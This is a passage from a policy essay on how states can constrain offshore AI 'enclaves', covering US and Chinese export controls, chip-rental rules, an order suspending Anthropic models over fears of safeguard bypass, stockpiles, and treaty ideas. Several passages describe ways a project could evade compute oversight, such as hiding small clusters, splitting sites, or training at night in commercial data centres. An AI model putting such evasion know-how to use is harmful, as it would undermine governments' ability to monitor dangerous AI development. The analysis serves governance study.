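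An American who trained a powerful model in an enclave would not face such charges today, because Congress has not made it a crime. Such a law would have a precedent in American export rules, which restrict what US citizens may do for missile projects in certain countries. Those countries included the United Arab Emirates until July 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

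China already tries to control where its AI specialists go. Manus, an AI company founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, moved staff and operations to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. The Jerusalem Post reports that new Chinese rules target such moves, which critics call "Singapore-washing", and forbid companies in sensitive sectors to transfer skilled staff abroad without approval. A Chinese developer might therefore face difficulties even before its staff reached an enclave.

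The United States can also put pressure on foreign companies through banks. In 2005 the US Treasury labelled Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a money-laundering concern because of its North Korean accounts. Macau is part of China but has its own courts, laws and currency. These did not stop depositors from rushing to withdraw their money, and the Macau authorities had to take over the bank. Any bank that needs dollars would hesitate to lend to a project on an American sanctions list.

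### How export controls follow a chip

The United States can control American chips even after they leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, can require a licence to send an American chip from one foreign country to another, or to pass it to a new user within the same country. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology can also need a licence, even if it has never been in the United States. In 2023, for example, BIS told foreign chip factories that they would need its licence to supply two blacklisted Chinese chip designers, as the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported.

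The rules also depend on the buyer's nationality. Under guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May, advanced chips need a licence if the company that will use them, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese developer could not avoid the licence requirement by registering a subsidiary in Próspera.

For other companies, the rules depend largely on where the chips are going. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS introduced it because it feared that buyers there were passing chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Microsoft can therefore still import chips into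 Johor without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one.

Exports to three older groups of countries also need licences. These groups have long included Oman, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and Tajikistan, but not Honduras. Under the current rules, Reef Labs could probably import its chips to Roatán without a licence. But BIS released the November rule three days before it took effect, and it could add Honduras just as quickly if large shipments started to arrive.

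The United Arab Emirates has better terms. Since July 2026, its government agencies have been able to receive advanced chips without a licence, as have eight American companies (including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google) and their subsidiaries. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, have the same exemption until 6 April 2027, and must apply again if they have not become American companies by then. Everyone else needs a licence, including companies the Emirati state owns. If Reef Labs registered in Abu Dhabi's financial centre and wanted chips for the big campus nearby, it would have to ask BIS for a licence or a place on the list.

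American officials have also used such permissions to get promises from host governments. In 2024 BIS created a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure". A host that makes such a promise has its own reason to watch what happens inside its zone.

### Rented computing

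A developer that cannot import chips may be able to rent them. For years American law did little to prevent this, because BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the November rule narrows this exception but does not abolish it. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

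The new rule still doesn't treat the rental itself as an export. It requires a licence for the *chips* if the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million. For an H100, this measure is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the eight bits that each one handles:

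1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is low, since a data centre with 760 H100s needs only about 1.3 MW. An operator can't avoid it by splitting the chips among linked data centres, because the rule counts them as one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

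If the supplier or BIS found out, the rule would stop an enclave from renting a large number of chips to a Chinese developer, but not to a British, Indian or American one. The United States wrote these controls to slow China down, and for now they restrict an enclave mainly when it has ties to China.

### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a licence before any foreign national could use its models Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

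The department feared that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process. On 26 June a second letter let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. Both models were back in service on 1 July, according to the legal site Lawfare.

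The order has a doubtful legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had long said that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. An essay for the Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the models but not any controlled technology they might reveal. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls the use of export law unprecedented. One customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

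Whatever a court decides, the order worked on the day it arrived, and no other measure in this section has worked that quickly. Anthropic could not risk defying the government because its managers, staff and business were in the United States. If Reef Labs had developed its own model on Roatán with foreign staff, American officials would have had a weaker legal claim over the model and fewer people to threaten, though they could still have cut off Reef Labs' supply of chips.

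The episode could therefore make enclaves more attractive. A developer that might lose its main product in an afternoon has some reason to move its computers and researchers abroad. It would have to move early, because an order like the one in June would also forbid it to send the model out of the country. But the November rule abolished a dormant classification for AI model weights, so the United States no longer has a standing licence rule written specifically for them. To stop such a transfer, officials would probably have to act against the individual company before the model left the country.

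### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A company would need permission to run a model on servers abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not to serve foreign customers through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas would get a simpler licence.

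China's draft export controls would ban some exports outright. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, gives as examples the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and companies must register certain transfers until the rules are final. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from an account linked to Chinese state television, reports that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad.

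If the draft becomes law, a Chinese company wanting to install an unreleased model in an enclave would need its government's approval. But the exemption for public technology leaves a large gap, because an enclave could still download and modify the best Chinese open-weight models, and no government could take back the copies. China could close part of this gap only by stopping its companies from publishing their next models, and those companies would then lose foreign users.

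### Stockpiles and slow detection

Export controls are much less effective once the chips have arrived. A government can block further shipments, but it cannot switch off the chips an enclave already has. Some of those chips will break over time. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 148 faulty chips and 72 memory failures in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail each year. An enclave that started with 100,000 chips and could neither repair nor replace any would still have about 75,000 working after three years.

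A stockpile would therefore last long enough to train a model, so an enclave could finish a dangerous project it had already equipped despite a ban on further sales. The ban could still stop the enclave from becoming a lasting rival to the largest companies.

The outcome then depends on how soon other governments notice. They can hardly miss a 168 MW site, with its cooling equipment and power lines, and independent researchers already use satellite pictures to track data centres of that size. But the pictures do not show who is using the chips or what for, and operators can use the same data centre to answer customers' questions by day and train a model at night.

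Smaller shipments are harder to follow. In November 2026 members of the US Congress were asking whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chips that may have been diverted through Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Their questions don't prove that anyone broke the law. But an investigation in a secretive enclave would probably be harder than one in Singapore, which has an efficient customs service and good relations with Washington.

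### When the strongest outside state is the patron

The United States controls most of the strongest measures that can be used against an enclave from a distance. Other governments can make little use of them if the United States wants the enclave to succeed.

The United States supplies chips to the United Arab Emirates on special terms, has praised the country as a military and commercial partner, and sees the AI campus in Abu Dhabi as a success for American industry. If European governments thought a model trained there was dangerous, they could not expect the United States to cut off the chips. The Emirati government would also have little reason to close a project it had helped pay for.

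A patron keeps control for itself. BIS has an officer in the Emirates, chooses which companies may receive chips without a licence, and has put an expiry date on the permission for the two Emirati firms. Supporters can fairly say that this gives the United States more influence over safety than it would have if the Emirates bought Chinese equipment. The project is sheltered from most governments but not from the United States, and its safety depends largely on what the United States asks for.

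A patron's demands can change. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for certain chips for China would be refused with case-by-case review. Ten months later BIS tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Both decisions were part of a wider argument over trade and security, and a government that relied on American controls to contain an enclave would have had no say in either.

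Other states have some influence. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. But all three depend on American protection, so they are unlikely to block a project that Washington supports. The European Union can set conditions for access to its market. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies offer there, wherever they trained them, and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover. The Act matters to a company like OpenAI, but it doesn't cover a model that its developer never offers in Europe.

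China is the rival with the most leverage. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its licence to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The rules also included China's own version of the foreign direct product rule, according to the law firm Freshfields. China could in principle have used them to hold up parts for a data centre that the United States supported. Within weeks it suspended the rules as part of a trade truce but left the legal framework in place, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A great power may well prefer to trade such a measure for something it wants, such as lower tariffs, rather than use it against somebody else's enclave.

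Other governments could still use force against an enclave. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that feared a rival's AI project could sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking the data centre. An enclave without a patron would be an easy target. Thailand needed only a few navy boats to remove a seastead. An attack on an enclave under American protection could start a war with the United States, so other governments might tolerate the project.

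### Agreements that reach non-members

An international agreement could use trade restrictions to discourage states from hosting enclaves. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed one in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify states whose AI rules met a common standard. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified states or to import goods that those states had made with AI.

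Because the certificate would belong to the whole state, a host could lose it by exempting a single zone. If Malaysia let one developer in Johor skip the required safety tests, every Malaysian data centre might lose its supply of chips. That would give a small host a reason to refuse exemptions, since it could otherwise keep the rent and leave most of the risk to others.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, used a similar method. Its members stopped trading in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, which therefore lost customers and suppliers. Nearly every country joined, partly because of the threat of losing trade, but also because members paid poor countries to replace the chemicals and manufacturers had developed substitutes. A host that gave up a profitable AI project might likewise expect something in return, such as cheap access to computing power elsewhere.

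Hidden data centres are harder to deal with. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superhuman AI an extreme danger, published a draft agreement that would require members to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s need about 27 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few homes with electric heating on a cold night, so no satellite could find them. Inspectors would need records of who had bought each chip and informants inside the project. The draft also provides for action against dangerous projects in non-member states, but members would first have to know that a project existed.

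No agreement of this kind is in force, and any future one would face the problem of patron states protecting zones they favour. If the United States and China both joined an agreement and were committed to it, few host states could resist them. If either wanted an exception for a favoured zone, the other would probably ask for one too.

Governments could enforce a treaty on ships more easily than on hidden servers. In 2004 the United States made agreements with Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, three of the largest ship registries, to speed up searches of ships that might be carrying weapons of mass destruction. Under the Liberian agreement, American officers may board a ship if Liberia does not answer their request within two hours. Similar agreements on AI would let American officers inspect a floating data centre almost as quickly, if it flew the flag of one of these countries.
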